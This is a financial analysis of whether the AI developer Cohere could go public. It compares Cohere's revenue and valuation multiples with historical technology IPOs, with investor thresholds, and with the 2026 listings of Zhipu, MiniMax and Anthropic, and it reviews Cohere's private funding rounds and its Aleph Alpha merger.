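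Securities rules make the leaders' comments and silences harder to interpret. American law restricts how a company can promote its shares before it files for an IPO, and regulators can treat an enthusiastic interview as promotion. Salesforce had to delay its listing in 2004 after its chief executive, Marc Benioff, took part in a *New York Times* profile. Lawyers therefore tell executives to stop discussing an IPO as it gets close. Chadwick could be following this advice, but a finance chief with no listing to prepare would be just as quiet, so his silence is almost worthless as evidence.

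Gomez's willingness to answer the Journal's question is slightly more useful, because it suggests that Cohere was not about to file publicly in November 2026. If a public filing had been weeks away, Cohere's lawyers would probably have wanted him to decline. But he could have given the same vague answer if the company had already submitted a confidential draft to regulators.

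## How large software firms were when they went public

On revenue alone, Cohere was already large enough to go public when CNBC reported the memo, but it would have been small compared with the software companies that had listed most recently. The median technology company that listed in the United States in 2025 had $92.5 million in trailing revenue, according to Ritter's *Initial Public Offerings* (2026). The median for the six pure software companies that listed was $616 million, according to the venture capital firm Meritech, as cited in *Meritech's Look at 2025 Exits* on SaaStr, a site for software founders.

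Cohere's $240 million is annual recurring revenue (ARR), so comparing it with either median would overstate the company's relative size. Its trailing revenue is a better match, and was probably about $125 million in 2025 and $280 to $300 million in the twelve months to September 2026.

### Technology listings since 1980

Jay Ritter, an emeritus professor at the University of Florida, has compiled figures on 3,378 technology listings from 1980 to 2025. He takes each company's trailing revenue from its prospectus and adjusts it to 2024 dollars using consumer prices. The listings include hardware, telecoms and internet companies as well as software, but exclude biotech, shares priced under $5, shell companies formed to buy another business, and foreign companies that list through depositary receipts.

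| Year | Technology listings | Median trailing revenue | Same, in 2024 dollars | Median for venture-backed IPOs only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1999 | 370 | $12.1 million | $22.7 million | $11.0 million |
| 2007 | 76 | $71.2 million | $105.2 million | $66.5 million |
| 2014 | 53 | $90.5 million | $119.3 million | $86.8 million |
| 2019 | 38 | $205.8 million | $252.2 million | $146.6 million |
| 2021 | 126 | $207.7 million | $234.3 million | $136.4 million |
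| 2024 | 15 | $115.8 million | $115.8 million | $217.9 million |
| 2025 | 34 | $92.5 million | $89.7 million | $136.2 million |

From 2004 to 2007, the median revenue of technology companies going public each year was between about $90 million and $110 million in 2024 dollars. From 2017 to 2021, it was between $227 million and $252 million. The median age at listing also rose, from eight or nine years to between 11 and 13. Cohere, founded in 2019, would have been young for a 2026 listing.

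The median sales figures for 2022 to 2024 are close to useless because only 6 to 15 technology companies listed in each of those years. The 2023 median was $6.5 million. For 2024, an older table still in Ritter's companion collection on company sales, also called *Initial Public Offerings* (2026), lists seven venture-backed technology IPOs with a median of $115.8 million, while the newer table lists eight with a median of $217.9 million.

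The 2025 group is bigger, and its low median is a little misleading. Venture-backed companies had almost the same median revenue in 2025 as in 2021, so the fall came from the rest of the sample, which in 2021 included some large companies that private equity firms had bought and then listed. Cohere's estimated $125 million for 2025 would have been slightly below the $136.2 million median for companies that, like it, had venture backing. Its estimated revenue for the year to September 2026 is higher than any yearly median in either of Ritter's series, even after adjusting for inflation.

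### Why the medians for 2025 disagree

Other counts of the same year give much higher numbers.

| Group of 2025 listings | Who counted | Median revenue |
|---|---|---|
| All technology listings (34) | Ritter | $92.5 million |
| Venture-backed technology IPOs (23) | Ritter | $136.2 million |
| Venture-backed technology IPOs | Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) | $246 million |
| Technology IPOs outside software | Meritech | $378 million |
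| Pure software IPOs (6) | Meritech | $616 million |

The SVB figure comes from SaaStr's *$340 Billion in VC, But Fewer Deals Than Any Year This Decade*, which calls it the highest for any group of listings in the modern venture era. SVB's median is $110 million higher than Ritter's, though both counted venture-backed technology companies. SVB probably left out some of the smallest listings or defined "technology" differently. Meritech counted 21 technology IPOs, while Ritter counted 31, plus three direct listings (in which a company's existing shares start trading), so Meritech almost certainly left out small ones.

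Average revenue at listing is higher than the median. An SVB report from earlier in 2025, summarised in SaaStr's *SVB's State of the Markets Report*, put the average at $526 million, up from $196 million in 2010 to 2013. The medians are the better guide because a few very large companies can raise an average far above what is typical.

Cohere's business is closest to those in Meritech's software group. Even with $280 to $300 million in trailing revenue, it would have had less than half the group's median. But the group has only six companies, all willing to list in a weak year. One or two smaller software listings could have lowered the median by $100 million or more.

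### Individual software listings

Software investors usually compare companies by annual recurring revenue (ARR). Since many listed companies don't report it, Meritech calculates *implied* ARR by multiplying the latest quarter's revenue by four. Meritech's *When to IPO in the Age of Uncertainty* (2024) uses company filings to give the size of several well-known companies when they listed. The table below adds HubSpot and SPS Commerce, from SaaStr's *What's the real bar to IPO today?*; the web analytics company Similarweb, from SaaStr's *5 Interesting Learnings from Similarweb at $260,000,000 ARR*; and a planned listing, from Walker's *Entrata IPO Shows Profitable SaaS Can Still Win* (2026).

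| Company | Year of listing | ARR at listing | Type of ARR | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPS Commerce | 2010 | $50 million | Not specified | SaaStr |
| HubSpot | 2014 | $100 million | Not specified | SaaStr |
| Shopify | 2015 | $149 million | Implied | Meritech |
| CrowdStrike | 2019 | $313 million | Reported | Meritech |
| Snowflake | 2020 | About $500 million | Implied | Meritech |
| Similarweb | 2021 | $190 million | Not specified | SaaStr |
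| Samsara | 2021 | About $500 million | Implied | Meritech |
| Klaviyo | 2023 | $650 to $750 million | Implied or reported | Meritech |
| Rubrik | 2024 | $650 to $750 million | Implied or reported | Meritech |
| Figma | 2025 | About $1 billion | Implied | SaaStr |
| Entrata | Planned in 2026 | About $575 million | Implied | Walker |

SaaStr's numbers are looser than Meritech's. It gives CrowdStrike $500 million of ARR at listing, a level the company reached a few months later.

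Implied ARR is usually lower than reported ARR for a fast-growing company, because it reflects average sales over the quarter, while reported ARR reflects contracts in force on the last day. If Cohere's ARR rose steadily from about $160 million to $240 million in the last quarter of 2025, its implied ARR for that quarter was about $200 million. The same calculation gives $370 to $390 million for September 2026.

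At the time of the memo, Cohere was close to the size Similarweb had been when it listed, and somewhat larger than Shopify had been. By September 2026 it was larger than CrowdStrike had been at listing, but smaller than Snowflake or Samsara. Every company in the table that listed or planned to list after 2021 was much larger than Cohere.

Data from 2026 add little. Stout's *IPO Trends* (2026) counts 11 technology, media and telecoms IPOs in the first half of the year, or 6 percent of all listings, down from 14 percent in 2025. SaaStr's *2026 Is the Biggest IPO Year in History* (2026) reports that venture-backed companies of all kinds completed 44 IPOs by 28 July, compared with 50 in all of 2025, but that good business software companies mostly did not go public. The chief executive of Databricks, a large private data company, said it was a bad year to go public.

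Some of these companies had large losses when they went public. Snowflake lost about $350 million on revenue of about $265 million in its last full financial year before listing, and its gross margin was only 56 percent. Figma lost more than $700 million on revenue of about $750 million in 2024, mostly because of a one-off charge for employee shares. Its gross margin was 88 percent and, according to SaaStr, it was generating cash. Cohere's gross margin of about 70 percent is between the two and would not be unusual, but its cash use, which it has not disclosed, could matter much more.

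Technology companies often lose money when they go public. Only 24 percent of those in Ritter's 2025 group were profitable. The average net loss across all venture-backed IPOs in the first part of that year was $58 million, according to PitchBook figures in freewritings.law's *VC-Backed IPOs in 2025* (2025).

### The supposed minimum

Investors disagree on the minimum size for a software IPO. In April 2024, Meritech advised companies to have at least $250 million in ARR or $200 million in trailing revenue. By February 2025, two Meritech investors, Alex Clayton and Cathy Choi, were recommending at least $400 million in ARR, SaaStr reported. Scale Venture Partners' example of a company ready to list has $250 million in ARR, growing 25 percent a year. An anonymous source quoted in SVB's *State of the Markets H1 2025* (2025) wanted more than $300 to $400 million.

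Cohere's $240 million fell just short of the lowest of these figures, and its estimated $400 to $425 million for September 2026 just reaches the highest. Depending on which investor they consulted, a reader of the February memo might have concluded that Cohere was nearly ready to go public or that it needed another year.

These are investors' opinions about which companies' shares will sell well. The New York exchanges have no revenue minimum anywhere near $240 million, and much smaller companies list regularly. *Initial Public Offerings (IPOs)*, a set of SEC statistics, shows that the median company IPO in the United States raised between $10 million and $16 million in recent periods. Many of those companies have hardly any revenue.

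The medians are also a poor guide to the minimum revenue needed to go public, because they cover only companies that chose to list. A company that could have listed at $200 million of revenue but waited until $800 million raises the median, even though investors might have bought its shares earlier. Waiting has become easier for companies with access to plenty of private money, for which PitchBook's *Q1 2026 Global Unicorn Tracker* (2026) describes the IPO as having become optional.

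Many large companies seem to be waiting to go public. SVB's *State of the Markets* (2026) says half of American venture-backed technology unicorns (private companies worth at least $1 billion) have revenue above $800 million, more than double the $400 million it calls the benchmark for an IPO. That is hard to believe as a count of companies, since SVB's earlier report found that only a quarter had the $300 million then "typically needed". SVB may mean that companies with that much revenue account for half of the unicorns' combined value. Even so, some very large companies could go public now and haven't, so revenue is a weak predictor of when Cohere will.

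### How smaller companies have done after listing

Meritech disputes the better argument for a minimum size, which is that small companies do badly once they list. It points to a group of companies that listed with up to about $500 million of implied ARR and have since passed $1 billion. By April 2024, the median company in that group was trading at 9.1 times its IPO price.

But Meritech picked companies that had already succeeded, so the 9.1 shows only that a small company can do well. In the same article, Meritech found that listed software companies with less than $400 million of implied ARR had lost money for investors who bought at the IPO price. Many had listed in 2020 and 2021, when prices were very high. Similarweb, for example, was worth $1.6 billion when it listed in 2021. By the time its ARR reached $260 million, its growth had slowed to 16 percent and it was worth $841 million.

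Ritter's test is fairer because it includes companies that failed. He compares technology companies' share performance with the wider market's over three years, starting from the close on the first day of trading. His sample covers companies that listed from 1980 to 2023, excluding the internet bubble years of 1999 and 2000. Companies with more than $100 million of sales (in 2024 dollars) beat the market by an average of 13.7 percentage points, while those with less trailed it by 15.6 points.

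Size mattered more than profit in this sample. Loss-making companies with sales above $100 million still beat the market by 11.1 points, while profitable ones with lower sales trailed it by 12.7. Ritter answered "Sales" when asked in Schwab's *Are Initial Public Offerings (IPOs) Worth It?* what separates the best IPOs from the worst. A few enormous winners can dominate averages like these, so the averages are a poor guide to any single company.

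Cohere probably passed $100 million in trailing revenue during 2025. If new technology shares tend to disappoint below a certain revenue level, Ritter's figures suggest that level is far below the $250 to $400 million that investors recommend. But his technology tables don't divide companies above $100 million by size, so there could be a second threshold at, say, $300 million that they don't show.

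Investors in recent listings have given more weight to profit. SiliconANGLE (2026), citing PitchBook data, reported that half of the companies that were profitable when they listed in 2025 traded at least 45 percent above their IPO price through the end of the year. One year is a short test, but investors in a Cohere IPO would probably have had those results in mind.

### What fast growth can make up for

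Meritech mainly argues that investors pay for growth and reliability rather than size. It says large companies have higher revenue multiples mostly because a company has to be good to get large. When it compared listed software companies in April 2024, differences in ARR explained only 11 percent of the differences in their revenue multiples.

Growth explains much more. Meritech (2026) estimated in August that one extra percentage point of expected revenue growth raised a software company's multiple by the same amount as 3.8 extra points of free cash flow margin (the share of revenue left as cash after running costs and investment). Its 2024 estimate was almost three points. So public investors have become more willing, at least in relative terms, to accept cash losses from a fast-growing company.

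Cohere's fast growth helps its prospects of going public. Its ARR grew by more than 165 percent in the year to September 2026, while the median software company that listed in 2025 was growing at 35 percent. In 2024 Meritech wrote that a company with $300 million of ARR and lasting growth of 75 percent would be the fastest-growing listed software company, and that analysts and large funds would be keen to follow it.

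Many investors use the "Rule of 40", under which a healthy software company's growth rate and free cash flow margin should add up to at least 40 percent. A company growing at 100 percent could pass while burning cash equal to 60 percent of its revenue. At that growth rate, Cohere could burn about $174 million a year on revenue of $290 million. Its plans for computing infrastructure could push it past that limit, which would fall to 20 percent of revenue if growth slowed to 60 percent.

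Cohere looks weaker on how reliably it can forecast revenue. The person quoted by SVB thought a company's ability to predict its next twelve months of revenue mattered more than its ARR. Listed companies give investors a forecast and are expected to beat it. According to SaaStr, about 80 percent of successful listed software companies do so consistently. Cohere's forecasting record is mixed, and most of its customers are too new to have renewed. A year or two of accurate forecasts would probably help a listing more than another $100 million of ARR.

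### Why banks and large funds prefer big offerings

Large funds have reasons to avoid small IPOs. Suppose a fund manages $50 billion and wants at least $250 million in each company it owns, since anything smaller would barely affect its results. If a company worth $1.5 billion sells 15 percent of its shares, the offering is $225 million. The fund couldn't build its position even if it bought every share offered, and it would struggle to sell later without driving the price down. SaaStr says many institutions avoid IPOs of companies valued below $3 billion for these reasons.

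Small listed companies can also lose coverage by bank analysts, and with it the attention of investors. Meritech accepts this risk but says analysts drop slow-growing companies more often than small ones.

Recent offerings have been large. Wilson Sonsini, a law firm that advises on listings, found in its *2025 Technology and Life Sciences IPO Report* (2026) that 12 of 22 technology IPOs in 2025 were worth more than $500 million. The report covered only American companies with deals above $75 million, which makes the typical offering look bigger than it was. In Ritter's broader sample, the median technology company was worth $3.03 billion at the end of its first day of trading in 2025, up from $1.13 billion in 2017. So about half of the companies went public even though their value was close to or below the $3 billion that SaaStr describes as many funds' minimum.

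This preference concerns a company's value and the size of its offering, so Cohere's revenue matters mainly because it affects what investors would pay for the company. Clayton and Choi thought public investors were unlikely to pay more than 8 to 12 times ARR for a software company. At those multiples, Cohere would have been worth $1.9 to $2.9 billion on its $240 million, below the $3 billion line. On the September estimate of $400 to $425 million, it would be worth $3.2 to $5.1 billion and could raise $500 million or more by selling about 15 percent of its shares. Cohere has therefore probably grown enough since the memo that the practical objection to small IPOs no longer applies to it.

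But $3.2 to $5.1 billion is at most a quarter of the $20.5 billion at which private investors valued Cohere in October 2026, not counting the new money they put in. Cohere would need about $1.7 billion of ARR to be worth $20.5 billion at 12 times ARR, roughly four times the September estimate. If it kept growing at its recent rate of 18 to 21 percent a quarter, that would take about two years.

Public investors might pay a much higher multiple for a company that has been growing as fast as Cohere. Snowflake's IPO valued it at far more than 12 times its ARR. But valuations of ordinary software companies have been falling, and a drop in early 2026 had already worsened the outlook for listings, according to PitchBook's *Q1 2026 US VC Valuations and Returns Report* (2026).

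Companies sometimes accept a lower price to list. According to Meritech, the median software company that listed in 2025 traded 10 percent below the price in its last private round. A 10 percent fall is tolerable, but a 75 percent fall would be very hard to explain to employees and recent investors. PitchBook (2026) named the gap between private and public prices as a major reason why older unicorns had not listed as of June 2026. For Cohere, that gap is probably a bigger obstacle than the size of its revenue.

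## What the listings of other AI developers show

Stock market investors have paid well over 12 times revenue for shares in AI developers with less revenue than Cohere. The Chinese developers Zhipu and MiniMax listed in Hong Kong in January 2026, and Anthropic listed in New York in November. Cohere could probably find public buyers too, but perhaps not at $20.5 billion, because that is a much higher multiple of revenue than investors pay for Anthropic.

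### Two smaller developers in Hong Kong

Zhipu, a Beijing company also known as Z.ai, is probably the listed company most similar to Cohere. It sells AI models to businesses and public bodies, and about 85 percent of its revenue comes from models installed on customers' own machines. Sacra estimates that private deployments make up the same share of Cohere's revenue. MiniMax, from Shanghai, is less similar because it earns most of its money from consumer apps, such as one for chatting with invented characters.

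| | Zhipu | MiniMax |
|---|---|---|
| First day of trading | 8 January 2026 | 9 January 2026 |
| Revenue in 2024 | About $43 million | About $31 million |
| Latest revenue in the prospectus | About $27 million (first half of 2025) | About $53 million (first nine months of 2025) |
| Net loss in the same period | About $330 million | About $510 million |
| Money raised | About $560 million | About $620 million |
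| Value at the offer price | About $6.6 billion | About $6.5 billion |
| First-day change in share price | Up 13% | Up 109% |

Zhipu and MiniMax each reported about $65 million in trailing revenue in their prospectuses, roughly half of what Cohere probably booked in 2025. So AI developers don't need $240 million of revenue to list, or even $100 million. Investors also accepted huge losses. Zhipu lost about $12 for every dollar of revenue in the first half of 2025. MiniMax's loss was nearly ten times its revenue, although much of it was an accounting charge on shares held by earlier investors.

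Investors paid about 100 times trailing revenue for both companies at the offer price. Cohere's $7 billion valuation in September 2025 was a lower multiple, about 56 times its estimated revenue for that year.

The Hong Kong listings of Zhipu and MiniMax are an imperfect guide to a listing in New York, where Cohere's January job advert suggests it would go public. Investors in Hong Kong had hardly any other way to buy shares in a Chinese company that mainly develops AI models. Each company also sold less than a tenth of its shares, and a small supply can push a price up quickly. Both stocks reached several times their offer price by late February. Fund managers in New York can now buy Anthropic instead, so scarcity alone probably wouldn't persuade them to pay 100 times revenue for Cohere.

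### What Anthropic showed investors

Anthropic sent American regulators a confidential draft of its prospectus on 1 June 2026. The public first saw the accounts on 26 October, in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). A week later, the company added third-quarter results.

Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was $16.96 billion, up from $1.38 billion a year earlier, according to Rijo (2026) in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* that revenue rose 47 percent from the second quarter to the third, down from 144 percent growth the quarter before. Cohere's ARR has been growing by an estimated 18 to 21 percent a quarter, so even after the slowdown Anthropic was growing more than twice as fast, with about 200 times the revenue.

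Anthropic lost $104 billion on revenue of $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026, according to ABC News' *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026). But $94 billion of that loss was an accounting charge related to its financing. Anthropic had borrowed money through convertible notes, which are loans that can turn into shares. As the company became more valuable, so did the shares it owed the lenders. Accounting rules count that increase as a loss, even though no cash leaves the company.

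The operating loss, which excludes that charge, was about $1.3 billion over the nine months, or 4 percent of revenue. In the first half of the year, Anthropic's operations brought in $3.9 billion more cash than they used. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) puts the amount left after capital spending at about $3.45 billion. So investors bought shares in a business that was close to breaking even but had large costs ahead. Cohere aims to make a profit by 2029.

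Those future costs were the main worry about Anthropic. It has committed to spend about $895 billion, 11 times its yearly revenue at the latest rate, and nearly all of that is for computing. Tully found that Anthropic can't cancel about 70 percent of its main infrastructure contracts, by value. Cohere plans to invest $1.2 billion in Canadian computing by 2030, only about three times its estimated ARR. It could reasonably present itself to investors as the less risky company in this respect, as long as its plans don't grow.

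Anthropic also disclosed the kind of customer figures that Cohere has kept private. Rijo reported that by the end of September, more than 11,900 customers had each brought in at least $100,000 over twelve months, and about 250 had each brought in more than $10 million. *Anthropic's S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the five largest customers accounted for about a quarter of revenue in the first nine months of the year.

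Anthropic put its net revenue retention at about 900 percent, which means that existing customers were spending about nine times what the same group had spent a year earlier. Cohere's rate can't be higher than 265 percent, because its total ARR, which includes new customers, grew to only 2.65 times its earlier level. A rate of 150 percent would be excellent for an ordinary software company, but investors comparing the two prospectuses might still find it disappointing.

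### The offer and the first weeks of trading

Some investors had talked of a $2 trillion valuation for Anthropic a few weeks before its listing. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic sets IPO range valuing it at up to $1.4 trillion*, reported on 10 November that the company had set a price range of $70 to $78 a share, which valued it at only $1.4 trillion at the top. Demand then proved stronger than the range suggested, and Anthropic raised the number of shares on offer from 825 million to 980 million and priced them at $83.

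Anthropic (2026) announced that the banks also used their option to buy another 147 million shares, which brought the offering to $93.5 billion. The company received $91.6 billion of this, and existing shareholders received the rest. Seven technology companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, bought a further $26 billion of shares privately at the same price. The total was $119.5 billion, the most any company has raised in a listing.

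| Date in 2026 | Event | Share price | Compared with the offer price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 November | Anthropic sets the offer price | $83.00 | |
| 19 November | First trade | $111.50 | 34% higher |
| 19 November | Highest price of the day | $114.99 | 39% higher |
| 19 November | Close | $97.17 | 17% higher |
| 20 November | Shares down 8.5% | About $88.90 | 7% higher |
| 24 November | First fall below the offer price | Under $83 | Lower |
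| 3 December | Close, worked back from the next day's gain | About $82.80 | Slightly lower |
| 4 December | Close | $91.88 | 11% higher |

The first-day prices come from CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) and Gulf News' *Anthropic jumps 17% in biggest Wall Street IPO ever* (2026). The next day's drop comes from Almazora's *Anthropic stock sinks 8.5% as AI selloff swamps record-setting IPO* (2026), and the last close from EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s ANT Falls More Than 2% in Dec. 7 Overnight Trading* (2026).

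Investors who got Anthropic shares at the offer price were ahead on 4 December, while anyone who bought at the first trade had lost about 18 percent. When the shares first fell below $83, one analyst called it "the real price discovery", though analysts at Canaccord, Oppenheimer and Wedbush stayed positive (Dina, 2026, *Anthropic shares fall below their $83 IPO price for the first time*). Two and a half weeks of trading is too short to settle what Anthropic is worth. The stock also gained 11 percent on 4 December alone, and such large swings make it an unreliable guide to pricing Cohere.

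Private investors valued Anthropic at $965 billion in May, including the money they put in. The IPO price made it worth about $1.5 trillion, so they made a large gain. Cohere might instead trade below its last private valuation, like the median software company that listed in 2025.

### Cohere's price beside Anthropic's

Cohere's September 2025 valuation of $7 billion was about 29 times the $240 million of ARR in the memo. Its valuation in the October 2026 private round, $20.5 billion before new money, was about 51 times an estimated $400 million of ARR. Most of the difference between these multiples comes from the dates, because the first divides a September valuation by ARR at the end of December. Cohere's ARR in September 2025 was probably $150 to $160 million, which gives a multiple of 44 to 47. Its valuation nearly tripled over the following year mainly because its ARR grew almost as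 much.

Anthropic's market value on its first day of trading was nearly $1.3 trillion, counting only existing shares. Its fully diluted value, which also counts shares that employees are due to receive, was about $1.75 trillion. Private valuations are usually fully diluted, so the larger figure is the fairer one to compare with Cohere's $20.5 billion.

Comparing revenue also requires a common measure. Anthropic reported a run rate of $81 billion, probably for the end of October, according to Ehsan (2026) in *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped*. A run rate, like Cohere's ARR, is annualized revenue, but the two may not match exactly. The table therefore also uses the latest quarter's revenue multiplied by four, and trailing revenue. The Cohere figures and the other companies' trailing figures are estimates.

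| Company and price | Value | Multiple of ARR or run rate | Multiple of latest quarter times four | Multiple of trailing revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cohere, October 2026 private round | $20.5 billion | 48 to 51 | 53 to 55 | 68 to 73 |
| Anthropic, offer price | $1.5 trillion | 19 | 22 | 42 |
| Anthropic, close on 4 December | About $1.65 trillion | 20 | 24 | 47 |
| Zhipu, offer price | $6.6 billion | | | About 100 |
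| MiniMax, offer price | $6.5 billion | | | About 100 |

Anthropic's trailing revenue figures fit the multiple of "about 40 times" given in BNN Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s post-debut stumble delivers reality check for AI trade* (2026), a Reuters report. Some analysts considered even that expensive. Harrison Rolfes of PitchBook said that at this price "the growth plan is largely priced in".

Cohere's private investors paid a multiple of current sales more than twice Anthropic's, though Cohere is growing much more slowly. The gap is narrower on trailing revenue because Anthropic has grown so fast that its revenue over the past twelve months is far below its current annual rate. At 20 times ARR, Cohere would be worth $8 to $9 billion, about 60 percent less than in October. To be worth $20.5 billion at that multiple, it would need about $1 billion of ARR, which it would reach around the end of 2027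 if its recent growth continued.

Investors could reasonably give Cohere a higher multiple than Anthropic. A company with $400 million of ARR can double it by winning a few hundred more contracts, while Anthropic would have to add $81 billion a year to double its own. Cohere also has customers who want to run AI on their own premises, and some of them might not consider an American supplier. Investors in Hong Kong paid an even higher multiple for Zhipu, which has a similar business.

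I expect these arguments to narrow the gap but probably not close it. Anthropic's growth is too far ahead, and its prospectus shows how much existing customers are spending, while Cohere would be asking investors to rely on customers who have mostly been with it for less than a year.

### The market in late November

The S&P 500 and the Nasdaq each fell more than 2 percent on Anthropic's first day of trading, Gulf News reported. American indexes reached seven-month lows, and some Asian markets fell by up to 4 percent the next morning, according to Stan (2026), in *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*.

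Investors doubted that the heavy spending on AI would pay off. They also worried about the recent departure of Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and the anger about AI that voters had shown in the American midterm elections. Another worry was that rising interest rates would make debt unaffordable for some data centre developers, according to a CNBC report relayed in Milwaukee Sun's *Anthropic prices IPO at USD 83 per share*.

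Anthropic's listing probably added to the selling, but it can't explain much of the fall. Rieger noted that analysts thought many traders had sold other technology shares to make room for Anthropic. This is plausible, and sales can push prices down by more than the amount sold. The selling had started weeks earlier, though, and a 2 percent drop in Apple, Microsoft and Nvidia alone would erase about $250 billion of value, twice what Anthropic raised.

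SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI, listed in June at a valuation of $1.77 trillion. It reached $2.1 trillion on its first day and had slipped to about $1.95 trillion when Anthropic listed five months later. Investors who bought at the listing price were still ahead, but SpaceX's valuation is a poor guide to what they think of AI models because the company also earns money from rockets and satellites.

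OpenAI is the other large developer known to be preparing a listing. It has filed confidentially and expects to go public in 2027, according to the same CNBC report. A confidential filing doesn't commit a company to a date, or to listing at all. Anthropic described its own draft filing as giving it "the option to go public".

### Whether Anthropic makes a Cohere listing easier

The optimistic case is that Anthropic has already explained much of this kind of business to stock market investors. Fund managers have now studied how an AI developer earns and spends money, and bank analysts will follow the industry. Anthropic also sold its shares above the planned price range during a sell-off, so a good AI developer can attract investors even in a bad market.

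RBC, BMO and TD, three large Canadian banks that Cohere might hire for its own offering, all helped to sell Anthropic's shares. Two of them belong to banking groups that are Cohere customers.

Anthropic's offering may also show Cohere how to keep control in Canada. In *Anthropic's Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement (2026)*, a single special share gives the founders 50.1 percent of the vote on most matters, and a trust elects most of the board. Business partners such as Google hold shares with almost no voting rights. Investors bought the stock anyway. Cohere could copy parts of this structure, but a company with weaker growth might have to accept a lower price for its shares.

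Individual investors were also keen. Anthropic set aside up to 20 percent of the offering for them, according to *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO* (Revell, 2026). The News International's *Anthropic stock drops after IPO as AI trade faces reality check* (2026) reported that they put about $772 million into the stock on the first day, the most that Vanda Research has recorded for a debut. But Almazora cited Vanguard data showing that most of the fund company's clients who choose their own investments stayed out. Cohere has no consumer product, so it would probably attract fewer individual investors than a company whose chatbot they use.

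The pessimistic case starts with how much money these listings absorb. Anthropic, SpaceX and the chipmaker SK Hynix raised more than $200 billion from public offerings in under six months, and OpenAI may come next. If Anthropic's insiders face the usual six-month lock-up, many of their shares will also reach the market from about May 2027. Stan reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, says demand for AI shares far exceeds supply, but OpenAI is preparing to sell shares too.

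I doubt a shortage of investors' money would be much of an obstacle for Cohere. If it sold 15 percent of its shares at its October valuation, it would raise about $3 billion, less than 3 percent of what Anthropic raised. Funds that want a different kind of AI company could find that much even in a crowded year. They may have less time for a small offering if OpenAI is on its roadshow in the same month, but Cohere could avoid those weeks without waiting years.

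The comparison with Anthropic is a bigger problem. Before November, Cohere's bankers could have argued for almost any revenue multiple, because no leading American developer had a market price. Now investors can look up Anthropic's multiple every day, and in early December it was less than half the multiple Cohere's private backers had just paid. A rise in Anthropic's shares would help Cohere, as Gomez suggested when he congratulated the company, but the shares would have to reach roughly $220, with no change in revenue, for the two multiples to match.

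## How Cohere has raised money without listing

Cohere has raised money privately about once a year since 2023, each time at a higher valuation. As long as it can keep doing that, it can put off finding out what stock market investors would pay for its shares. The financing it announced in October 2026 could bring in more than eight times what it raised in all of 2025.

### The rounds before 2026

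Investors valued Cohere at $2.2 billion in June 2023, according to the University of Toronto's *Nvidia, Salesforce double down on Canadian AI startup Cohere*. PSP Investments, which manages the pensions of Canada's federal employees, led the next round in July 2024, according to *Cohere raises US$500M Series D* (Hemmadi, 2024).

| Date | New money | Valuation | Main investors named |
|---|---|---|---|
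| July 2024 | $500 million | $5.5 billion | PSP Investments |
| August 2025 | $500 million | $6.8 billion | Radical Ventures, Inovia Capital |
| September 2025 | $100 million | About $7 billion | Business Development Bank of Canada, Nexxus Capital Management |
| October 2026 | Up to $5 billion | $20.5 billion before the new money | Schwarz Group, Government of Canada, Nvidia |

BetaKit's *Cohere secures $500 million USD at $6.8-billion valuation* put the August 2025 valuation 24 percent above the previous year's. That overstates investors' enthusiasm. If both valuations included the new money, as headline figures usually do, Cohere was worth $6.3 billion just before the August investment, only about 15 percent more than in July 2024. Its annual recurring revenue (ARR) had probably at least tripled in that time.

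The valuation rose to $7 billion a month later, mostly through addition and rounding. Bloomberg's *Nvidia-Backed Cohere Valued at $7 Billion as Capital Flows In* (2025) describes the $100 million as a second close, meaning a late addition to the same round. Adding it to $6.8 billion gives $6.9 billion, which rounds to $7 billion.

In 2025 Cohere could raise money easily, but not at a spectacular valuation. It described the August round as oversubscribed, meaning investors offered more than it accepted, in a statement that PSP Investments republished. Two institutions owned by the Canadian federal government also invested, Export Development Canada in 2024 and the Business Development Bank of Canada in 2025.

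BetaKit reported that all of the August money went to the company, so employees could not sell shares in that round. They got the chance in a secondary sale that October. Some had worked at Cohere for five or six years by then, and without the sale they would have had good reason to press for an IPO. The sale relieved that pressure only temporarily, because Cohere opened it only to current employees and the company's valuation has since nearly tripled. Staff who kept their shares will probably want another chance to sell.

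### A merger paid for in shares

Cohere and Aleph Alpha described their April 2026 deal as a merger. *Cohere reaches terms with German peer Aleph Alpha* (Soltys, 2026) reports that a source familiar with the deal told BetaKit that Cohere, the larger company, was buying Aleph Alpha. The ownership split reported in the press that April fits a purchase, with Cohere's shareholders getting about 90 percent of the combined company and Aleph Alpha's about 10 percent.

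The *Financial Times* reported that the combined company would be worth around $20 billion. On those figures, Aleph Alpha's owners would receive shares worth about $2 billion. Cohere's share would be worth $18 billion, over two and a half times its valuation seven months earlier. Aleph Alpha had raised about $126 million in venture funding, according to *Cohere and Aleph Alpha agree to merge in reported $20B deal* (Deutscher, 2026).

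The $20 billion valuation deserved some scepticism at the time, because the two sides in a share swap bargain mainly over how to split ownership. Aleph Alpha's owners would get 10 percent of the same company whether the press release gave its value as $10 billion or $20 billion, and nobody has to pay the higher figure in cash. The valuation became much more credible in October, when investors agreed to buy new shares at a similar price.

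Schwarz Group, the German retailer that owns Lidl supermarkets, was already a shareholder in Aleph Alpha. In April it pledged €500 million to the combined company and agreed to lead its next funding round. The pledge was valued at $600 million in the announcement and at $573 million by Deutscher, a difference due to exchange rates and rounding.

The announcement also called the money "structured financing". Bankers use the term for deals with conditions beyond an ordinary purchase of shares, such as payment in stages, a loan that can turn into shares, or a guaranteed minimum return. The companies have not published the conditions, which could matter in a listing. For example, a loan that turns into shares would dilute other shareholders and could produce accounting losses like the one in Anthropic's prospectus.

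Cohere announced that the two companies signed a definitive agreement on 16 September 2026, subject to final regulatory approvals. Soltys reported that they expected to close the deal by the end of the year. On 29 October, Cohere was "in the final steps" of the acquisition, according to *Canada to invest $1.6 billion in AI firm Cohere* (Rieger, 2026). Neither company appears to have announced a closing since.

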